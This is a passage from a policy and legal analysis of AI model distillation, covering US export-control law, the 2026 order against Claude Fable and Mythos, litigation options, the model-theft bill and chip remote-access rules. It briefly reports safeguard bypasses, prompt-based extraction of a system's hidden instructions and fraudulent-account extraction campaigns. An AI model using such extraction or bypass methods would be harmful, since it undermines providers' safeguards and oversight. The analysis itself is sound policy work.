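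The inspector general wanted stricter rules, including one based on a person's country of birth. Universities objected strongly, and in 2006 the department dropped the idea and set up an advisory committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The committee concluded in December 2007 that the existing rule no longer served its purpose and should be replaced. It wanted the government to protect fewer technologies more strictly and to consider a person's wider ties instead of just their latest citizenship, but the department kept the citizenship test.

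Much of the burden falls on universities and on companies that employ foreign specialists. When teaching or research involves controlled technology, a foreign student's participation can require a licence even if nothing leaves the campus. Employers who sponsor skilled workers for certain visas must also state whether the job will require a licence.

The auditors examined licences and enforcement, not how much technology escaped, so their findings don't show whether the rule prevents transfers. A high approval rate could mean that the controls are pointless, or that employers don't apply for people who would be refused. But the rule has been hard to enforce even for employees whom a company knows by name, and it would be harder to enforce for API customers with false identities.

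### Four cases

Suppose an engineer in California shows a colleague with only Chinese citizenship how her company trains its reasoning models. If the method is in a published paper, the Export Administration Regulations don't apply. If it is a trade secret, it probably counts as "technology" under the regulations, since it is information for developing software, and the demonstration is a deemed export to China. She still wouldn't usually need a licence, because the control list has no entry for general methods of training language models. She might need one if her explanation included controlled technology, such as the design of an advanced chip.

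Sending a closed model's weights to a company abroad is the easiest case to classify. It is an export because the weights are the item itself and the file leaves the country. Whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If the provider instead posts the weights online for anyone to download, they become published and are no longer subject to the EAR. The law therefore restricts a sale to one foreign customer more than a release to all of them, even though the release puts irrecoverable weights in more hands.

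Most distillation disputes involve the third case. A customer in Singapore asks an American model to fix some code, and the API returns the corrected program. On a literal reading, the provider has transmitted source code out of the country, but ordinary code would be EAR99, and sending it to this customer would normally need no licence. The harder question is whether the provider has also exported the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the customer in Singapore receives none of the model's own code or weights.

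The control list classifies items by what they are, so uncontrolled answers remain uncontrolled even if there are a hundred million of them and they would make an excellent training set. The main exception is that exports to organisations on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign organisations, may need a licence even for EAR99 items.

In the fourth case, a customer abroad asks how to manufacture a controlled type of chip, and the model replies with unpublished details. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that such an answer could be "technology" because it is information necessary to make a controlled item. That seems right, since a human consultant who emailed the same details would be exporting them, and civil penalties under the EAR don't depend on intent. If the model had only repeated published papers, the answer would be outside the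 rules. It is unclear whether the rules apply when a model combines public facts into a method that nobody has written down.

The customer could be liable too. Section 734.15 requires authorisation for any act that causes a controlled release "to yourself or another person". Tricking a model into revealing controlled chip designs might therefore break the law, but collecting ordinary programming answers normally would not.

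### Whether a student model can receive an export

A foreign person, under the EAR, is an individual, company, organisation or government. A student model is none of these, so an American company doesn't make a deemed export by training its own student on its own teacher's text, wherever the student's base model came from. (The company still has to consider any foreign employees who read controlled material along the way.)

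When a foreign company trains the student model, the company is the recipient and the model is a tool it uses. Sending the training text out of the United States is an export whether or not anyone reads it.

The law is less clear if the training takes place on American servers. Suppose a foreign company rents computers in Virginia, where its software collects controlled technical answers and trains a student on them without any person reading them. A release by inspection has to reveal technology to a foreign person, which arguably hasn't happened. But a written exchange of technology with a foreign person can also be a release, and the company, which counts as a foreign person, has had such an exchange with the teacher's provider. This second argument looks stronger to the extent that the company controls the text and can read it at any time. When the company later sends the student's weights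 home, it exports a new item made in the United States.

A subsidiary incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if its parent company is in Beijing. It can therefore receive technology in the United States without a deemed export, although passing that technology to foreign employees or to the parent could count as an export. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is stricter than the law in this respect.

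A student model trained abroad could also fall under the EAR, because the rules cover foreign technology when controlled American technology makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. A model's ordinary answers don't count towards that share because they are not controlled. If the government decided to control them, someone would have to work out what share of a Chinese model's value came from Claude, and the reported cases show that no one is close to being able to measure that.

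### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

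The department was worried about hacking, not distillation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, although Anthropic maintained that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order matters for distillation because it treated use of a model as a release of it. If that interpretation is correct, the department could require a licence for every foreign customer, and a distiller's first request would be an unlicensed export.

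The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. In the letter, the department cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner.

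*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, considers whether distillation could justify this approach. The government might argue that access amounts to release because a customer who asks enough questions can extract a model's abilities. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

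The comparison is useful but imperfect. The exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. Distillation can also be far easier than reconstructing source code, as DeepSeek showed when it trained students from R1. A better objection is that a distiller trains a different model that can do some of the same things, without recovering the teacher's weights. The teacher's text could itself be technology if it were "necessary" to develop the student, but that is hard to argue when Guha, Hong and their colleagues got similar results from teachers that anyone can download.

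The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. Fable was widely available, but Anthropic sold access to it rather than publishing it, kept its weights secret, and restricted how customers could use its answers.

No court settled these questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that a legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. On June 26, the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

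Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items under the EAR, and the bill was still pending when the department sent its letter. An analyst should therefore treat the bureau's authority over weights sent abroad as settled in principle, its authority over technical answers as supported by a good argument, and its authority over all use of a model as untested. But the department can still send another letter, and a company that receives one will probably comply before disputing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a newer federal framework, unpublished as of mid-October, as a licensing system for AI models in all but name.

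### The control on model weights

For a time, the control list had an entry for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created classification 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The rule required a licence to export them to any country, with exceptions for some companies and allied countries.

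The rule also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them in a data centre using certain advanced chips subject to American rules. Under a note, this included fine-tuned or compressed models, so copying a controlled model and training it further would not have removed it from the list.

But the rule would not have covered most distillation, because a developer who trains its own base model on Claude's answers doesn't possess a modified copy of Claude. If the student was large enough, the rule might have applied because of the computing power and chips used to train it, regardless of which model taught it. Publishing the student's weights would have taken it outside the rule, and most of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

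The government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, but the text on model weights was still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19 and also contained the new restrictions on chips. The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when the department sent its letter about Fable in June, although the department had already promised not to use it.

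Since November, the control list has had no entry specific to model weights, even though sending a model's weights is the only kind of transfer certain to pass on everything the model can do. A closed model's weights are presumably EAR99, so a company could send them to an ordinary commercial customer in most countries without a licence. In practice, companies guard their best weights for their own reasons.

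### China's draft rules

China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft published on October 16 would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre, while a Malaysian customer could send questions to the same model in China without a licence.

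This resembles the traditional American position, but the Chinese draft states it explicitly, whereas American companies must rely on old advisory opinions. It would also let foreign developers keep training student models on Chinese models' answers. Companies that wanted only the answers would lose little, but those that needed to run a restricted model on their own machines could face delays.

Both systems also exempt technology that is already public. China's draft would exempt existing open-source releases and papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. American developers could therefore keep building on published Chinese models, although later versions might arrive more slowly. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as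 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

### Licensing bulk outputs or teaching services

The United States could change its own rules to cover distillation directly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on the control list, known as 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for models that worry the government. Publishing them would at least let every company see whether its models were covered, which a private letter does not. To regulate teaching, though, the government would have to decide when a set of ordinary answers counts as an export that needs permission.

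| What would require a licence | What the provider would have to know | Who would be caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any foreign use of a listed model | Each user's nationality and location | Nearly all foreign customers, and foreign staff of American ones |
| More than a set volume of answers | Which accounts belong to the same buyer | Software companies, testers and resellers with honest customers |
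| Answers containing controlled technical information | What each answer would help someone make, and whether it is already public | Engineers and scientists asking about published work |
| Answers that the buyer will use to train a competing model | The buyer's plans | Universities, and companies training small models for their own use |

A volume limit would not reliably separate distillers from ordinary customers, because heavy ordinary use can exceed a distiller's needs. A foreign software company that gave Claude 1,000 jobs a day, each like the 30-step example with 465,000 tokens in total, would use about 170 billion tokens in a year. That is slightly more than the low estimate for everything that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected by February 2026. The new text alone would come to about 11 billion tokens, more than twice as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A distiller could also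 stay below the limit by splitting its requests among thousands of accounts. No practical limit would catch teaching like that of Ishmam and Marino, which needed corrections to only 15 failed runs.

A rule based on the customer's purpose would cover the right conduct. The EAR already contain rules of this kind, which require a seller to get a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the buyer intends a restricted use. But an API provider sees the questions a customer sends, not any training the customer does with the answers. The provider could ask every large customer to sign a statement that it won't train a competing model, but the resellers who already open accounts with false identities would sign it too.

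Unlike a contract, such a rule could reach vendors who had never dealt with the provider. If bulk outputs were controlled items, a vendor who sold transcripts from Singapore to Beijing would be re-exporting them and would face American penalties. That might deter vendors with business in the United States. It would do less to deter sellers without business or assets there, and a publicly posted dataset would seem to fall under the exclusion for published technology. The EAR have long covered software and conversations, so R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Still, inspectors can't count copies of a text file as they can machines in a warehouse.

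The exclusion for fundamental research covers the results of research, but not controlled technology released to researchers for their work. If reasoning traces became controlled technology, a foreign doctoral student at a US university could need a licence to train a small model on them, even if the laboratory planned to publish everything. Much of the public evidence on distillation comes from experiments like this.

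The government could instead regulate teaching as a service. The EAR already restrict what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, regardless of where they work or what items they use. BIS could add deliberate help with training certain foreign models, such as writing worked solutions or grading a student's attempts under contract. This would suit cases in which the teacher knows whom it is helping, but not unauthorised distillation, where the provider teaches unintentionally. A broadly worded rule could also prevent an American company from adapting a model for a Japanese bank.

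Controls on technical answers have the firmest basis in existing law, and providers already filter some of the same subjects. But such controls would do almost nothing to stop a rival from copying a model's skill at programming or mathematics, the target of most of the reported campaigns. A control broad enough to stop that copying would also cover millions of ordinary answers, and a rival could still use open-weight models as teachers.

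## Choosing among contracts, sanctions and limits on computing power

A provider that catches a distiller can sue it, and a government can restrict what the distiller's company buys, sells or rents. Both can act whether or not a model's ordinary answers count as exports. The measures differ in whom they can reach, what the provider or government must first prove, and who else they burden.

| Measure | Whom it can reach | What someone must show | Who else bears a cost |
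|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | The account holder | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Almost nobody |
| Trade-secret or computer-misuse claim | Whoever took the material | A real secret, or access the provider had blocked | Researchers, if courts read the laws broadly |
| Entity List | Named companies | To officials, a significant risk to US interests | American suppliers |
| Asset freeze and ban on dealings | Named companies and anyone who deals with them | To officials, conduct that the sanctions cover | American companies that host or use their models |
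| Limit on rented computing power | Every developer with a Chinese parent | Where the customer is based and how much it rents | Chip sellers and foreign data centres |
| Paid licence to distil | Companies willing to sign | Nothing | The provider, which gives up part of its lead |

### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a contract claim is the obvious response to distillation. The provider must show that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss.

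Many of the reported campaigns would fail the first test. If a reseller opened the account under a false name, the reseller accepted the terms, and the provider has to prove that the reseller was acting for the laboratory. SenseTime, which bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, may never have agreed to any terms with Anthropic.

Proving a loss is also difficult. A distiller usually pays for its requests, so the provider is harmed mainly by later losing business to the student model. To put a figure on that loss, a court would have to decide how much the provider's outputs improved the student, and outsiders can't yet measure this for any of the disputed models.

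American courts have ruled both for and against websites trying to stop scraping, the automated copying of their pages. In 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors use fake accounts. After five years of litigation, the companies settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In 2024 another judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes and sells public posts. He reasoned that federal copyright law overrides contract terms that would let a website control the copying of text it doesn't own. A distiller could make the same argument, but a provider would have a stronger case than X did because its outputs come from a paid service, not public pages.

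### Trade secrets, copyright and computer misuse

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner took reasonable steps to protect it and someone acquired it by improper means. A model's weights easily qualify as secret, but a distiller never obtains them. It is hard to call a model's ordinary answers secret when millions of customers can buy them, and the Act expressly allows reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify, especially when a customer uses deceptive prompts to extract them.

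A provider might also argue that the collection of answers is secret even though each answer is not. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2020, in a dispute over a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could look up individual quotes on the owner's website, but the court held that a competitor who scraped enough of them might still have misappropriated the database.

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI system for doctors, sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used another person's medical credentials and hostile prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. The suit combined trade-secret, contract and computer-misuse claims, as a distillation suit probably would, but it concerned the instructions rather than the training of a student model.

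Copyright offers less because American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. Nobody owns the copyright in an answer that Claude wrote alone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also assign any rights the companies have in the outputs to the customer.

Copyright gives a stronger claim when people wrote the text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, bought about 25,000 sets of questions and answers from a contractor whose staff had drawn on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in more than 2,000 of the summaries and that fair use did not excuse it, partly because Ross meant to compete with Thomson Reuters. Ross appealed. Its purchase closely resembles distillation through a reseller, but Thomson Reuters could sue for infringement only because its own editors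 had written the summaries.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that someone entitled to use part of a system doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so a paying customer who trains a rival model against the terms probably doesn't break it either. A company that returns under new names after a ban is at risk, because in 2016 an appeals court ruled against a firm that had evaded Facebook's blocks and kept using the site after a formal warning. Alibaba's move to a second pool of accounts looks similar. But damages under this law mostly cover the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion, which could be tiny compared with the value of the training data.

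The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) says the White House considers both laws inadequate against large-scale extraction. That seems right for recovering damages. The laws are more useful for shutting down resellers, because it is easier to prove that a reseller used false identities and evaded bans than to prove what a student model gained from its teacher.

### Suing a developer in China

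Even a strong claim is hard to pursue against a Chinese laboratory. Delivering court papers through China's central authority can take many months. The best evidence would be the laboratory's training records, but Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. If the laboratory ignores the case, an American court can rule against it by default, but Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments.

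The effect of a judgment therefore depends largely on what the defendant owns outside China. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and business abroad, so a judgment could hurt it, but Moonshot has much less to lose. A provider can't easily keep the student model out of the United States either. The International Trade Commission can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power doesn't extend to data sent electronically, which includes downloaded weights.

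A lawsuit would also expose the provider to the defendant's questions about how it detects distillers and where its own training data came from. Resellers and data vendors with offices in America or friendly countries are better targets, and their records might show which laboratories bought the transcripts.

### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

The White House science office set out the US government's position on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal departments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it commits the government to share information with AI companies about distillers and their tactics, help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. None of these commitments imposes a penalty. The memorandum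 acknowledges that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, although they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republican congressmen introduced on April 15, would go further. Its process, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), has four main parts:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies would determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which have supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
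2. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on a public list. The Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days and update its report annually for three years.
3. Also within 210 days, the committee that controls the Entity List would vote on whether to add certain attackers, suppliers of accounts and companies they own.
4. The president could freeze the property of any identified company and ban Americans from dealing with it, but would not have to.

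The third part of the bill, as introduced, requires a vote only on attacks that take place after the first assessment ends. A company that stopped before then would still risk the public list and sanctions, but not a compulsory vote. Just Security describes the provision more broadly, as covering entities identified through the whole assessment process.

The definition of an attack matters more. It covers extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to develop or improve another model, if the customer evades access controls, uses false credentials or simply breaks terms that prohibit such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Some honest testing would show several of these signs, which is also a problem with the filters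 that providers use.

Any one of the three kinds of conduct is enough to meet the bill's definition, which covers any foreign person, not just companies in China or Russia. A Canadian university that trained a small model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, would therefore meet it. An American company that did the same would not, so the bill would not cover xAI's partial distillation of OpenAI's models. The bill also exempts training that the provider has authorised.

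Critics object that this bases federal sanctions on private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. One proposal would limit sanctions to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would cover the large campaigns and exclude most researchers, but it might miss a laboratory that only buys transcripts from others. Critics also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. As introduced, the bill sets no standard of proof and forbids officials to publish a provider's confidential information without its consent, so the public might be unable to check many of the accusations.

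The bill has wide support but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, and a vote of the full House is pending, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters may try to attach it to the annual defence bill. A milder bipartisan proposal from October would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on distillation and convene companies to discuss defensive cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

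### Escalating in steps

The argument for penalties is that distillation costs a laboratory little and carries almost no risk. Better detection makes it somewhat more expensive, but a laboratory that loses its accounts can open more. Just Security argues that only the government can impose penalties large enough to deter laboratories, and that it should do so in stages. The government would first add the responsible laboratories to the Entity List. If that failed, it would create a sanctions programme with intermediate penalties, and it could eventually freeze the laboratories' assets and pursue the resellers that supply them.

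The stages are meant to leave room for bargaining. A laboratory that still faces harsher penalties might give up its fraudulent accounts and accept checks, but it would have no reason to stop once every penalty had been imposed. The article therefore favors optional sanctions over automatic ones. It also supports the bill's assessments, because the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. With that information, a government could better fit the penalty to the conduct.

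*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the administration had still listed nobody for distillation by mid-October. A threat of listing deters less if its targets expect trade diplomacy to keep delaying it.

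The government did list seven companies in November, but the reason it gave was a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. They included the Singapore company Megaspeed and, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the government did not allege in the rule that any diversion took place. Officials can therefore list a company based on risk alone, which is far easier to establish than a court claim.

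### What a listing would miss

When a company is on the Entity List, sellers need a licence to send it anything subject to American export rules, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal. The listing doesn't stop the company from publishing a model or anyone else from downloading it. Since separate rules already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, listing a Chinese laboratory might do it only modest additional harm.

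The United States put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. Anthropic later attributed millions of exchanges to Z.ai in the summer of 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, relays an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The listing did not prevent distillation or progress. It may still have slowed the company, but nobody knows what Z.ai would have achieved with unrestricted suppliers.

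Open weights create a further problem for any control that names companies. Other developers can fine-tune, rename or learn from a published model without dealing with the listed company. Just Security favours listing but acknowledges this problem. The objection is strongest for abilities that a published model already has. A listing could still affect who builds the next model, and how soon.

Congress is also considering limits on what the government buys. Zhou describes a Senate proposal, section 1651 of the defence bill, that would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. A separate House bill would stop federal agencies from using software built on restricted Chinese models.

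Much would depend on how officials interpreted the word "substantially". The best OpenThoughts student models learned from the traces of QwQ, an Alibaba model, and Olmo 3's training used OpenThoughts data. If officials counted such data as a substantial contribution, the Pentagon could lose access to Olmo 3, an American non-profit's model. If they didn't, almost any developer could claim that the contribution of its Chinese data was minor.

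### Limiting rented computing power

Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips have rented them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, in force since November 19, as a way to close this gap. The bureau's authority over remote use is uncertain, so the rule regulates the chips instead.

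Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

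The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers.

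The 1,024-processor cluster that trained Olmo 3 would exceed the threshold if its processors were H100s. The 16 processors that Muennighoff and colleagues used to fine-tune a student on 1,000 traces would come to about 2% of it. The rule therefore restricts pre-training, large-scale reinforcement learning and serving many customers, but has little effect on fine-tuning with a teacher's answers.

Limiting computing power probably does more than limiting distillation. A developer can't buy reinforcement learning through a rival's API, so it has to do that stage itself, and Lambert regards it as essential. Chips are also easier to inspect than copied text, and officials can limit them without proving that a customer distilled anything. The early evidence also supports this view. Moonshot expects its major releases to take about twice as long if it loses all its foreign computing power, while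 safeguards against distillation caused only part of a roughly one-month delay at Z.ai. But Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, and a company facing a new rule has a reason to stress the harm.

By Epoch AI's rough estimate, distillation would shrink a developer's tenfold disadvantage in computing power to between two- and 3.3-fold. Halving the developer's computing power would then widen the gap to between four- and 6.7-fold, but ending distillation completely would restore the full tenfold gap, so losing distillation would set the developer back more than losing half its chips. The case for computing limits therefore rests mainly on enforcement, since no provider can end distillation completely while Chinese developers can switch to other teacher models.

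The two kinds of control also affect each other. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the model-theft bill, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. Tighter limits on chips give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil, since a teacher model helps most when computing power is short.

A developer may also get round the threshold, for instance by renting smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres. This would make pre-training harder, because it needs fast links between processors, but would be less of a problem for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether officials would treat such sites as linked.

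The rule burdens every customer with a Chinese parent company, including those that have never distilled an American model. It also burdens the data centres that serve them, and chip sellers have to investigate their customers' customers. The details may change, because the bureau is taking comments until January 19. The bureau states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule written by someone else.

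### The case against a crackdown

Lambert calls the reaction to distillation a "panic". His example of olmOCR, the GPT-trained program that prepared papers for Olmo 3, shows why a ban would be hard to confine to the large campaigns. A foreign laboratory that prepared its data the same way might be "improving" another AI model under the bill, even though that model learned mostly from scientists' papers. Research on distillation could also suffer. Allouah and colleagues had to train student models on the outputs of commercial models to test a defence, and a foreign team might drop such an experiment if it risked being put on a public list of attackers.

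Severe sanctions would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, have used them for customer service, coding and inventory. The House committees that investigated these companies found that price and the freedom to adapt the models were driving adoption. An American company could probably keep running weights it had already downloaded, but sanctions could interrupt payments, hosting and paid licences. Just Security recommends giving companies time to wind down business and issuing general permissions for harmless dealings. The law behind such sanctions exempts "informational materials", an exception that judges relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. Courts might decide that it covers free weights too.

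Many people also find the complaint hypocritical. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A distiller can reasonably ask why a machine's answers deserve more protection than an author's book. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, also notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is contested. The charge of hypocrisy is a good argument against treating all distillation as theft, but it does little to defend the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the customer did with the answers.

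China defends distillation as standard practice and has threatened countermeasures. Its response to a different American list suggests that the threat is serious. In June the United States added Alibaba, BYD and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Two weeks later China barred exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A ministry spokesperson called the move a response to the American list (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*). Penalties for distillation could therefore hurt American industries that have nothing to do with AI.

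Some officials and advisers think companies can handle much of the problem themselves. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that Anthropic's new safeguards reduce the need for immediate government action. Delaying government action is reasonable if the safeguards keep working and other providers adopt them. Otherwise, developers can switch providers, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google and Meta models.

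### Licences and negotiation

A provider can also sell permission to distil. Some providers already permit distillation in some form. OpenAI has offered customers tools for training its smaller models on its larger ones' outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed developers to train other models on the model's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation outright. The model-theft bill would not affect any such arrangements.

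A licence for a closed model could set a price, limit the fields the student model may learn, and require safety tests before release. The provider would know who was training the student, so it could also check whether the student still refused harmful requests after training. Licensing would suit universities, companies that want a small model for their own use, and developers in allied countries, who would otherwise have to choose between breaking the provider's terms and using a weaker teacher.

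Licensing is much less promising for the main dispute. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, and a provider would want a high price for helping a direct competitor. Chinese laboratories can already collect answers cheaply without a licence, or use open-weight models as teachers for free. A licence that forbade publishing the student's weights would also conflict with how most of these laboratories release their models.

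Talks between the American and Chinese governments have produced little on distillation so far. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The July meetings in Chengdu ended without concrete commitments.

A narrow agreement on fraudulent accounts looks more achievable than one on distillation itself. China would not have to concede that distillation is wrong, and American providers could check their own logs to see whether fraudulent traffic fell. In return, Washington could leave Chinese laboratories off the Entity List or ease some restrictions. But resellers make cheating hard to trace to a particular laboratory, and the agreement would do nothing about transcripts already on sale. The United States would also need to show that it would list a laboratory that broke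 the agreement, and it has avoided such listings since June.
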